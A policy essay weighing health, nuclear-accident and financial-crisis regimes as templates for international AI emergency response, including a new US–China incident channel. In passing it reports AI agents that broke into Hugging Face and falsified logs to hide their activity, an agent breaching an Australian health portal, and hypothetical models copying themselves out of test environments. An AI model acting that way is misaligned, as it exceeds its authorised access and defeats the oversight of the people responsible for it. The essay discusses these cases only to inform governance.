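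The rule works badly for minor events. If the OpenClaw agent deleted someone's emails, as China's cyber response team warned it might, the harm would be neither serious nor unexpected. But people in many countries can download the agent and nobody can recall the copies, so the third answer would be yes. The fourth could easily be yes too, because governments restrict foreign software for many reasons, including commercial rivalry. The incident would then have to be reported to an international body.

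Diseases differ in how easily they cross borders, so the third question helps to sort them. It sorts widely used AI models much less well, because nearly all of them are international from the day of release. A better rule for AI would require a yes to the first question and to at least one other. This rule need not exclude early warnings, because the first question covers harm that has not happened yet. A model that copies itself and then does nothing could still qualify, but people would argue about what might have happened. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did something unusual, but people could reasonably disagree about how much damage they might have done.

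Much of the procedure could carry over with little change. AI safety institutes could serve as focal points, provided they are staffed day and night. The 24-hour deadline for verification would be valuable because a journalist or security researcher may learn of an incident before any government does. Recommendations could expire after three months and, as under the IHR, offer a range of measures. An AI body might advise governments to check for an affected version, preserve logs, revoke a system's passwords or suspend access to it. Under the IHR, WHO must also take account of the need to maintain supply chains for food and medical products. For AI, the equivalent would be keeping hospitals and payment systems running while engineers withdraw a model.

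The duty to justify stricter measures would suit AI particularly well. A government that blocked a foreign model during an emergency would have 48 hours to give its evidence and three months to review the ban. Other countries could then more easily tell a safety measure from protectionism.

The world would not need a new body to declare an emergency after an attack with a pathogen designed with the help of AI. Such an attack would already come under the IHR, which require states to tell WHO about unusual health events whatever their origin. WHO must also immediately pass on any notification that falls within the competence of another intergovernmental organisation, so if governments created an AI body with competence over such attacks, WHO would have to alert it.

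### What has no equivalent

Annex 2 depends on countries agreeing about what they are reporting. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, a guidance page, links to case definitions for the four diseases that countries must always report. Laboratories in Peru and Norway can test a sample for a new influenza virus and reach the same answer. "Loss of control" has no such test, and Mengesha points out that harms from AI often lack clear boundaries. A list of AI events that governments must always report would probably have to consist of facts that an engineer can check. The theft of a frontier model's weights would be one, and a model running on a server that its developer doesn't control might be another. Even a short list would help, because officials could report an event without first judging how dangerous it was.

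The IHR define health measures to exclude law enforcement and security measures, which helps keep doctors and health ministries in charge of the system. An AI body could not make the same separation, because many AI emergencies would be crimes or attacks from the start. Police forces and intelligence agencies would hold the information other governments needed, and they may refuse to share it with rivals. A company may also want to keep an incident secret if it reveals a weakness in its product. A promise of confidentiality like WHO's might not persuade agencies or companies to share what they know.

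Surveillance is the largest gap. A clinic can notice excess deaths because it knows how many to expect, and its staff usually gain nothing by hiding them. AI has no such baseline, and companies own most of the data about failures. The World Internet Conference reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 to more than 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. Its figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news coverage, so part of the increase may reflect greater press attention to AI. The figures also omit incidents that companies have kept quiet.

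Some countries are building parts of a surveillance system. China's emergency law has a phase for surveillance and warning, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the standards committee TC260 has adopted the law's four-phase framework for AI emergencies. Elsewhere, a government may depend on what developers tell it. If the US government joined a system like the International Health Regulations and developers had a reporting deadline like California's usual 15 days, it could learn of an incident on the fifteenth day, notify the international body within 24 hours and still be on time.

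## The case for duties to notify and assist, on the nuclear pattern

Even a body that only gives advice, such as WHO, can declare an emergency against a government's wishes. The two nuclear accident conventions of 1986 require less of governments. Under the Early Notification Convention, a government must warn other countries if an accident under its control may send radiation across their borders. Under the Assistance Convention, a country in trouble may ask for help, and the countries it asks may refuse. Neither treaty gives anyone the authority to declare an emergency or give orders.

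The argument for copying this pattern in AI is that rival governments could accept it even if they agreed on little else. Giving a warning is embarrassing, but it leaves a government in charge of its own response and can protect that government. If an AI agent that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for an attack by the US government. A prompt explanation would then serve Washington as much as Beijing. Help is also easy to accept, because the country that asks for it decides what the helpers do.

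Some evidence suggests that rivals will agree to such duties. During the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and China signed both conventions on the day they opened for signature. Forty years later, an American administration that opposes global rules for AI agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. Swedish officials ruled that out, worked out that the wind had carried the contamination from the Soviet Union, and asked Moscow about it. That evening Moscow admitted the accident in a few sentences.

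The delay mattered because some protective measures work only if people take them early. Iodine protects the thyroid best if taken before exposure or within hours of it. Poland, which borders Ukraine, began handing it out on the evening of 29 April, more than three days after the explosion. Other governments had to decide whether to keep cattle indoors or warn people not to drink fresh milk without knowing how much radiation had escaped or whether more was coming.

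Government experts met at the IAEA in Vienna that summer and drafted both treaties in about four weeks. They worked this fast partly because the IAEA had already published non-binding guidelines on reporting accidents and on mutual assistance. This supports the advice of Wilkinson and colleagues to have draft texts ready before an AI crisis. The IAEA's members adopted the treaties on 26 September, five months to the day after the explosion. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) needed the consent of only three states and took effect on 27 October. The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect on 26 February 1987.

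### The duty to notify

The duty to notify depends on whether an accident could affect another country. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies if an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The treaty covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including reactors on warships. It also covers fuel and waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and radioactive materials used in medicine, industry, farming, research and spacecraft. An accident that killed many people but released nothing across a border would not count.

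Under the treaty, the government responsible for the accident decides whether the release might matter abroad, and if so, it must give notice "forthwith". The treaty sets no radiation dose that triggers this duty and no deadline in hours. The International Health Regulations leave governments less discretion because they include a decision chart and a 24-hour limit.

The government must tell the IAEA and every state that the accident has affected or may affect, either directly or through the IAEA. The first message gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The IAEA passes it on at once to the treaty's parties, its own member states, other states at risk and relevant international organisations. More detailed information must follow promptly:

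- the facility or activity involved
- the known or suspected cause, and how the accident may develop
- the quantity, composition and height of the release
- present and forecast weather and water conditions
- the results of radiation monitoring
- protective measures outside the site
- the expected behaviour of the release over time

A neighbour can use these facts to estimate when the radiation will arrive and decide how to respond. The government must update them as the accident develops and, as far as it reasonably can, answer questions from affected states. It may provide information in confidence, which limits how others can use it. Each party must name a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

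The list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons. Article 3 allows states to notify others of accidents outside the list but does not require it. The five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have all declared that they intend to report accidents with weapons anyway. An AI treaty would probably need a similar compromise, because few governments would accept a duty to report on the systems their armed forces and intelligence agencies use. The treaty would then be weakest for those systems, where a misunderstanding between rivals could do the most harm.

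### Help on request

Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a country may ask for help even if the accident began somewhere else. It can ask other parties, the IAEA or other international organisations, and it must specify what it needs. Each party decides whether it can help, how much and on what terms. Parties must also tell the IAEA in advance which experts, equipment and materials they could provide.

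Unless the countries agree otherwise, the country that asked for help directs and coordinates it on its own territory. The helping country appoints someone to supervise its people and equipment and work with the local authorities. Both sides must protect any confidential information they learn, and either can ask to end the arrangement.

Under the treaty, the helping country may offer its services free, and it should consider the needs of developing countries and countries without nuclear facilities when deciding whether to charge. If it charges, the country that requested help must repay the costs. The requesting country also normally handles legal claims for damage that the helpers cause, so other countries don't have to fear being sued for sending a team.

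Smaller accidents show how this works. In December 2001, three men gathering firewood near the village of Lia in Georgia found two abandoned radioactive sources and used them to keep warm. Georgia lacked the necessary expertise and asked the IAEA for help, but remained in charge of the response. Hospitals in France and Russia treated the two men with the worst injuries, and the IAEA helped Georgian teams recover the sources.

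### The emergency centre, the severity scale and the register

A small permanent staff makes the treaties usable. The IAEA opened its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna in 2005, and someone there is on call at all times. When a report arrives, the staff check it with the country's official contact point and post it on a secure website for other governments. They can also ask a government about a rumour. Since Fukushima, the IAEA has also given governments its own assessment of how an accident may develop, which slightly weakens the claim that nobody outside judges the country concerned.

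The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale helps officials explain an event to the public. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima were both rated 7. The country where the event happened chooses the rating. Because a sound rating may take days or weeks, the IAEA advises against using the scale to trigger emergency measures. But Gruetzemacher's severity classes for AI determine which measures responders take, so they would need to choose the class almost immediately.

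The register of help, the Response and Assistance Network, lists teams from more than thirty countries by speciality, such as finding lost radioactive sources, measuring contamination or treating radiation injuries. When a country asks for help, the IAEA can find teams with the right skills and draft a plan for the countries involved to approve.

A register for AI could list malware analysts, specialists in recovering falsified logs, and engineers who can move a hospital's services to another supplier. Building it would take some effort, because many of these people work for private companies and governments would have to agree terms with their employers beforehand. But a government could join without revealing anything about its own AI systems.

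### Chesterman's agency

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would coordinate national regulation and enforce global red lines on the most harmful uses of AI. Maas and Villalobos note that it would also give early notice of emergencies.

One advantage of Chesterman's design is that warnings would go to an organisation with staff and technical knowledge. The IAEA was almost thirty years old when its members adopted the accident conventions, so they didn't have to create an organisation to run them, whereas AI has no comparable organisation.

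The difficulty is that the same agency would receive accident reports and enforce the rules. This causes few problems at the IAEA, whose inspectors look for nuclear material that a state might divert to weapons, because reactor accidents seldom involve diversion. In AI, the accident and the violation could easily be the same event. If losing control of a system crossed a red line, a government that reported it would be giving evidence against itself or one of its companies. The agency could promise not to punish anyone for what they report, as aviation authorities sometimes do, but it might then have to overlook serious violations. A separate channel for warnings would avoid this problem, and governments could agree to one much sooner.

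### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two leading AI powers have started with a channel of this kind. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line". Bessent said the next day that the two sides wanted to discuss protocols and agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. The line could carry warnings of a rogue AI anywhere in the world. Each government might also use it to tell the other when one of its own autonomous systems had done something that looked like an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

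Notices meant to prevent mistaken retaliation have a nuclear precedent from before Chernobyl. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. In some ways this agreement is a better model for the channel than the 1986 conventions, because it was between two rivals who mostly feared each other's reactions.

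The White House announced the channel late on 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's state visit. It described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the main points the next day in a one-page statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry described a communication mechanism for AI incidents, a dialogue in November, and a separate memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

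American officials presented the arrangement as limited. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This fits the argument that governments will accept a channel because it does not govern them.

Bessent said more in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control.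 But he warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

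It is unclear whether officials also held the AI exchange promised for November. A Board of Trade, another product of the summits, held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

A comparison with the Early Notification Convention shows how much the two governments still have to settle, at least in public:

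| | Early Notification Convention | US–China channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which events count | Releases that could affect safety in another country | Not defined |
| Who receives the warning | States at risk and the IAEA, which tells the rest | The other government |
| How soon | "Forthwith" | Not announced |
| What the warning contains | A list of data on the accident and its spread | Not announced |
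| Who sends and receives it | Named authorities, available at all hours | Not announced |
| Help | A separate treaty | Not announced |

Experts disagree about the threshold for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a Chinese website and did no damage would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo's would produce more warnings, and each side would learn to use the channel before a crisis, but each warning would probably get less attention from senior officials.

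Which office is responsible may matter even more, because an earlier attempt had staffing problems. When the United States and China held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. The American team consisted of technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, a difference that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called a mismatch. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

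The new channel could end the same way. Its main American sponsor is a Treasury Secretary who will eventually leave office, and Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. By contrast, a state that wants to leave the Early Notification Convention must give a year's written notice.

### Where the analogy with radiation fails

The Soviet Union could keep Chernobyl secret for only two days because radiation sets off detectors wherever it lands. Any government that hides a large release today gains little, because it should expect its neighbours to discover it. The treaty adds to this pressure by letting a country without nuclear activities ask the IAEA to study setting up a radiation monitoring system on its own territory if it borders a nuclear state that hasn't joined.

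Some kinds of AI incident are easier for outsiders to see than others. A worldwide outage is obvious to every customer, and the victims of a cyberattack often notice it, though they may not know who or what attacked them. If a model copies itself out of a test environment and then does nothing conspicuous, perhaps only its developer could know, and even the developer may miss it. VOA reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report.

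A duty to notify would be more valuable for AI than in the nuclear case, but also harder to rely on. A warning about a hidden AI system would tell other governments something they could not find out for themselves. For the same reason, a government that stayed silent might never be caught. The duty would work best for incidents that other governments have already noticed but not understood, because the government responsible then has a strong motive to explain.

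The Soviet state owned its reactors, but governments would have to learn about an AI incident from companies, including under a system like WHO's. Triolo therefore thinks both governments would first need domestic rules requiring the major companies to report serious incidents.

Forecasters can also roughly predict how radiation will spread. Wind and rain determine which countries are at risk, so the treaty asks for weather data. An AI agent can move to any server, in any country, that accepts its connection or its stolen passwords. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there, and a US–China channel would not have warned the Australian government. The IAEA solves this problem by passing each notification on to all its members. If the US–China channel works, other governments will have good reason to ask for access to its warnings.

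Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI than for reactors. Knowing the height and composition of a radioactive cloud would do little to help a rival build better reactors, but a description of how a model escaped might reveal what the model can do or how to steal it. Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how it protects sensitive information. The nuclear treaty suggests a partial answer, which is to report little beyond what the recipient needs to protect itself. For AI, that might mean reporting the servers an agent is using, the signs of its intrusion, the passwords it has stolen, and whether it is still running.

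Assistance would also work differently. Georgia needed doctors and equipment from abroad, whereas a country under attack from a foreign company's AI agent would mostly need the company to switch the agent off. Its government would do best to ask the company's home government to intervene, but under rules like those of the Assistance Convention, the home government could refuse.

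## The case for coordinating national authorities, on the pattern of financial crises

Countries sometimes help one another even when they are free to refuse. In the financial crisis of 2008, the United States' central bank lent hundreds of billions of dollars to other central banks, which passed the money on to banks in their own countries. No treaty obliged the United States to help, and no international body declared an emergency or gave an order.

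People who want the same approach to AI argue that only institutions that already have money and legal power can act in a crisis, and that they can do so within days if their officials know one another and have agreed on their tools beforehand. An international body with its own emergency powers would then add little and might take years to negotiate. A forum where national authorities prepare together would be easier to set up, and rival countries could join it because it couldn't give them orders.

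### Dollars for foreign banks

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many European banks had borrowed dollars from American mutual funds. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, one large fund lost money on Lehman's debt, and frightened investors withdrew from the others. The European banks could borrow euros from the European Central Bank (ECB), but they owed dollars. In a panic, only the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) could supply dollars, as VoxEU's *International cooperation and central banks* points out.

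The Fed used currency swap lines. A swap consists of two trades, according to the Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines*. Suppose a euro costs $1.30. The ECB sells the Fed €10 billion for $13 billion and agrees to buy the euros back for $13 billion on a set date, at most three months later. Because the rate is the same both times, the Fed loses nothing if the euro falls. The ECB pays interest and lends the dollars to banks in the euro area. If a bank fails to repay, the ECB takes the loss and still owes the Fed.

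The Fed could act quickly partly because it dealt only with foreign central banks and did not have to judge the health of the banks they served. It opened the first two swap lines in December 2007, with $20 billion for the ECB and $4 billion for the Swiss National Bank. On 13 October 2008 the Federal Reserve (2008) agreed to give the ECB, the Bank of England and the Swiss National Bank as many dollars as their banks asked for. By 29 October it had approved lines for 14 central banks. Lending peaked at $583 billion in December, a quarter of the Fed's assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020). The foreign central banks repaid all of it.

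The Fed did all this under its ordinary authority to trade in financial markets. It used its emergency powers for other measures, such as rescuing the insurer AIG, but the swap lines needed no trigger. The lines weren't new either. *The Evolution of the Federal Reserve Swap Lines since 1962* (Bordo, Humpage and Schwartz, 2014) traces them to an effort to protect American gold reserves, and argues that swaps calm a crisis partly by showing that central banks are cooperating.

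### Interest rates, guarantees and emergency loans

On 8 October 2008 six central banks cut their interest rates together. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008) carried their joint announcement and reported that the Fed had cut its rate by half a percentage point to 1.5%. The ECB (2008) took its decision by teleconference. ThinkAdvisor's *Seven Major Central Banks Cut Interest Rates* (2008) reported that China's central bank, which was not part of the announcement, cut its rates later that day. Each bank used its own legal power, and no common body had to vote.

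Rescuing the banks took public money, which only governments could commit. On 10 October the finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Seven (G7) rich countries met in Washington and published a one-page, five-point plan. It included a promise to use all available tools to prevent the failure of banks that mattered to the whole system. The plan contained no sums, but governments announced their own amounts within days. Britain said on 13 October that it would put £37 billion into three banks, and the United States said the next day that it would buy up to $250 billion of bank shares. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, later described the Washington meetings as a "watershed" in a speech published by ForexLive (2010).

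The Group of Twenty (G20), which includes China, India and Brazil, moved more slowly. Its leaders first met in November 2008 and agreed on a $1.1 trillion programme in London on 2 April 2009. Much of that money went to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. The leaders promised to treble the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion.

The IMF created its Emergency Financing Mechanism in 1995 after a crisis in Mexico. When a country faces a sudden crisis, the IMF's management can speed up negotiations, and its board can then decide within about three days of receiving the papers. Hungary reached an outline agreement with the IMF in late October 2008, and the board approved a $15.7 billion loan on 6 November. The procedure shortens the timetable but gives the IMF no new power, and the country still has to ask for the loan and accept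 conditions. An AI body could have a similar procedure even if governments refused to give it emergency authority.

Countries had unequal access to help. When Mexico asked for a swap line, Fed officials worried about intruding on the IMF's territory, according to Brookings (2018). Mexico got $30 billion on 29 October, as did Brazil, South Korea and Singapore. Hungary and many other countries got no line from the Fed and had to seek help elsewhere.

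### What the Financial Stability Board can and cannot do

The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board, the international body most closely associated with the 2008 crisis, only in April 2009. It replaced a smaller forum that the G7 had founded ten years earlier. The old forum promoted financial standards to countries that had no seat in it, which Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) describes as a basic problem of legitimacy.

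The Financial Stability Board has members from 24 countries and territories and the European Union. They include the United States, China and Russia, along with the IMF, the World Bank and the bodies that write international financial standards. Under the Board's charter (2012), members assess weaknesses in the financial system, exchange information and review one another's rules. The Board also runs early-warning exercises with the IMF and supports planning for the failure of large international banks.

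The charter gives the Board no power to declare an emergency, lend money, guarantee a bank's debts, take over a failing bank or order a regulator to act. The Plenary, the meeting of the members, makes all decisions by consensus, so a single determined member can block one. Members commit to implementing international standards, and the Board can report publicly on whether they do. But under its final provisions, the charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations".

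The Board's main contribution to crisis planning is a set of 2011 standards for dealing with failing banks. They call for a crisis-management group for each of the world's thirty or so most important banks. Each group consists of supervisors, central banks and finance ministries from the bank's home country and the main foreign countries where it operates. The home authorities lead the group, which prepares a plan for rebuilding the bank or winding it up without cutting off essential services.

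### Credit Suisse in March 2023

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, was on the Board's list and had such a group, with Swiss, American and British authorities. After months of withdrawals by customers, its share price plunged on 15 March 2023. Four days later the Swiss government announced that its larger rival UBS would buy it for 3 billion Swiss francs.

| What the authorities had agreed beforehand | What they did |
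| --- | --- |
| The home and main foreign authorities prepare a plan together | Swiss officials had the plan ready that weekend and stayed in contact with their American and British counterparts |
| The regulator turns certain bonds into shares to rebuild the bank's capital | The regulator left those bonds alone and wiped out about 16 billion francs of a riskier type |
| Investors carry the losses, and taxpayers are protected | The government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses and 100 billion francs of central bank loans |
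| The process follows existing law | The government issued emergency ordinances, which also let the sale go ahead without a shareholder vote |
| Standing swap lines supply dollars | The Fed and five other central banks moved from weekly to daily dollar lending |

The Swiss did not follow the central part of the plan. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, argued that following it would probably have caused an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board concluded in its October 2023 review that the plan had been a workable alternative. Nobody can test either claim, because no authority has used such a plan on a bank of that size.

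The preparation still had some value. The Swiss government could negotiate a sale knowing it had a fallback, and officials abroad already knew whom to call. But those officials could not make Switzerland carry out the plan. Improvised parts of the rescue also ran into legal trouble. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had lacked a sufficient legal basis for wiping out the riskier bonds, and the regulator appealed.

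The swap lines held up much better than the plan for Credit Suisse. The six central banks had made them permanent in October 2013, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines*, and used them heavily in the pandemic. Exante Data's *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic* found that lending rose from almost nothing on 18 March 2020 to $449 billion on 27 May. By 2023 staff had operated the lines many times, whereas the plan would have been tried for the first time, on a Sunday night. For AI, this suggests that agreements should cover tools that officials also use in small incidents, or at least rehearse often.

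### The proposals for AI

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, propose a Geotechnology Stability Board, named after the Financial Stability Board. It would pool expertise from national regulators and respond to AI crises before they spread. It would also have a direct line to the large technology companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman compare to banks that are important to the whole financial system. Companies have no seat on the Financial Stability Board, though its chair can invite them to particular sessions.

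Bremmer and Suleyman also want their board to have clear authority to take down an extremely dangerous model that someone has uploaded, or to direct national authorities to do so. The Financial Stability Board has no such power. They add that states should always keep a final veto over policy decisions, but they don't explain what would happen if a government vetoed a takedown. Their board would closely resemble the financial one if it couldn't direct governments, but that power would place it among the bodies that can order a halt.

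A group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, proposed a more gradual approach in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states first to develop authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents on their own territory. These national authorities would then write a global contingency plan together.

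The signatories call the arrangements "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions". Through them, national authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, preparing contingency plans and setting tripwires (warning signs that call for action). An international body would bring the authorities together and see that states adopted a minimum set of measures. Over time it might also help enforce safety rules, for example by making market access depend on compliance.

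The order of these steps is the proposal's main strength, because national authorities that can't act have little to coordinate. But the statement does not settle who would put the contingency plan into effect in an emergency, or how quickly. Futurism noted that it also leaves open whether the new bodies would be part of the United Nations.

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) proposes the most precise deadline. It was written after regulators in many countries reacted separately to sexualised images produced by the chatbot Grok. The article calls for a standing Rapid Response Network of the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, with China included. Members would have a binding duty to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crossed a border.

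Alongside the network, the large economies would sign notification agreements, which the article claims could take effect within months. When one country's regulator identified a widespread harm, the others would have a legal duty to respond "within their domestic capabilities". This goes further than the nuclear treaties, under which help is voluntary. But a government whose regulator has no power over AI developers could meet the duty by sending a letter. The article suggests a minimum response for all members, which would have to be modest enough for the member with the weakest laws to carry out.

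The Budapest Convention on cybercrime is a working precedent for a network like this. Its members keep contact points open around the clock, but according to Just Security, only parties to the convention can use them, and only for certain kinds of police cooperation.

### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House's March 2026 paper is mainly about how governments could get agreements like these signed. Wilkinson and colleagues think binding rules on AI are close to impossible at present, but that a crisis may briefly change this, so they want draft treaties ready.

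Their example is the Kigali Amendment, which governments adopted in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. American officials had drafted an amendment years before other governments were willing to accept it, so a draft was ready when opinion shifted. For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues want a draft with a fixed core that covers its scope, main obligations and basic approach to enforcement. The rest should consist of modules that governments can choose to fit the crisis, which might include one for a biological attack and another for a financial shock. Governments should also use existing enforcement mechanisms where they can.

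Wilkinson and colleagues also propose teams of technical experts from several countries that could diagnose a threat during an emergency, advise governments and help contain it. They think the international network of AI safety institutes would most likely host these teams. Wilkinson and colleagues would start with allies that already share intelligence, such as the G7 countries or the members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries. This would be quicker than waiting for everyone, but it would leave out China. It might also repeat the fault of the G7's old financial forum, which set standards for countries outside it. Wilkinson and colleagues make a similar criticism of the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, over which developing countries had little influence.

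They attribute the success of the 2008 response to four conditions: the crisis hurt all the major economies, experts understood how it was spreading, capable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act fast. A worldwide failure of popular AI models might meet the first two conditions, but a rogue agent might not, since it could badly harm one country and barely affect others while governments argued about who had released it.

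### Who can supply the remedy

The comparison with finance is weakest on the third condition, the existence of capable institutions. A central bank can create its own currency, so the Fed could relieve a shortage of dollars itself. An AI safety institute has no equivalent power. It can test a misbehaving model and warn people, but the developer controls the servers and accounts.

Wilkinson and colleagues report that regulators mostly depend on what developers choose to tell them or on voluntary agreements for access, and can't compel full disclosure of training data, model designs or safety test results. The main exception is the European Commission, which under the EU's AI Act can demand information about a general-purpose model and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. Elsewhere, institutes might exchange data within 24 hours and agree on what was wrong, but would still have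 to ask the company for help.

Supporters of coordination can reply that the institutes need not act alone. The Financial Stability Board includes finance ministries and regulators as well as central banks, and an AI forum could likewise include cyber agencies and ministries with legal powers. That would help where such powers exist, but American officials still have no quick legal way to force a shutdown, so coordination there would have to wait for legislation. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to give themselves emergency powers, with court-enforced limits, to demand data and temporarily restrict AI systems.

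Such laws would matter most in the countries where the developers are based. In 2008, the world needed dollars and only the Federal Reserve could supply them. In an AI emergency, the world might need a company in California to shut down a model, and the US government would be the obvious authority to require it. The Fed acted partly to protect American markets from trouble abroad. Washington might similarly stop an AI agent that was attacking foreign hospitals, since American hospitals could be next. But lending dollars earned the Fed interest at little risk, whereas stopping a popular model would cost an American company money and could disrupt its customers.

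Dependence on one country's goodwill has been a weakness in finance too. *Bankers' Trust*, a book on cooperation between central banks, concludes that the swap lines rest on the discretion of the Fed's chair. The Fed dissolved an earlier set of standing lines under Alan Greenspan in 1996, and chose to keep and use the present ones under Jerome Powell in 2020. Money and Banking's *Central Bank Liquidity Swaps* warns that allies who doubt other American commitments could also come to doubt its financial ones, and that losing the lines could worsen a crisis or even start one.

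The financial model fits better when the emergency is an outage. Hospitals and banks that have lost an AI service need a substitute, much as European banks needed dollars. Governments could agree in advance with cloud companies and rival developers to reserve spare capacity for essential services in one another's countries. This would be the nearest equivalent of a swap line. The suppliers could deal with a single authority in each country, as the Fed did, and that authority would decide which hospitals and banks to serve first.

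### The network of institutes today

The Just Security and Chatham House proposals both rely on the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024. By the time the proposals appeared, the network had changed its purpose and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new mandate focused on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

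The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, although Just Security's proposal includes both. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, members discussed tools for evaluating AI and the difficulty of testing agents, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute. They had also just completed their first joint guidance, which advises outside evaluators on, for example, choosing tests and keeping logs. The post does not describe any role for the network in reporting or responding to incidents.

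This work could still be useful in an emergency. If institutes test models in the same way, one is more likely to trust another's finding that a model is dangerous. The officials also get to know one another. Central bankers have long done this at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which the BIS's *Central bank cooperation and US dollar liquidity* describes as a forum for discreet exchanges and personal relationships.

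A duty to share incident data would be a modest addition to the mandate. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026), a report from a project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, found that incident reporting was among the most feasible areas for governments to cooperate on soon, because it need not expose sensitive technical details. The American institute, however, has described narrower aims for the network. It will "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous evaluation methods, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses it. Members that want the network to handle emergencies would first have to persuade the US government, which has the most influence over the leading developers.

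## The case for a body that can order a halt

Coordination among national authorities fails when the government with power over a developer decides not to use that power. Suppose a model that a company is training in California starts breaking into outside computers, and experts in several countries think the training should stop at once. A body like WHO could recommend a halt, and a network of institutes could agree on what was wrong, but the company could still refuse. Stopping would waste weeks of expensive computing, its engineers might trust their own safeguards, and its competitors would keep training. Its government might decline to intervene for much the same reasons.

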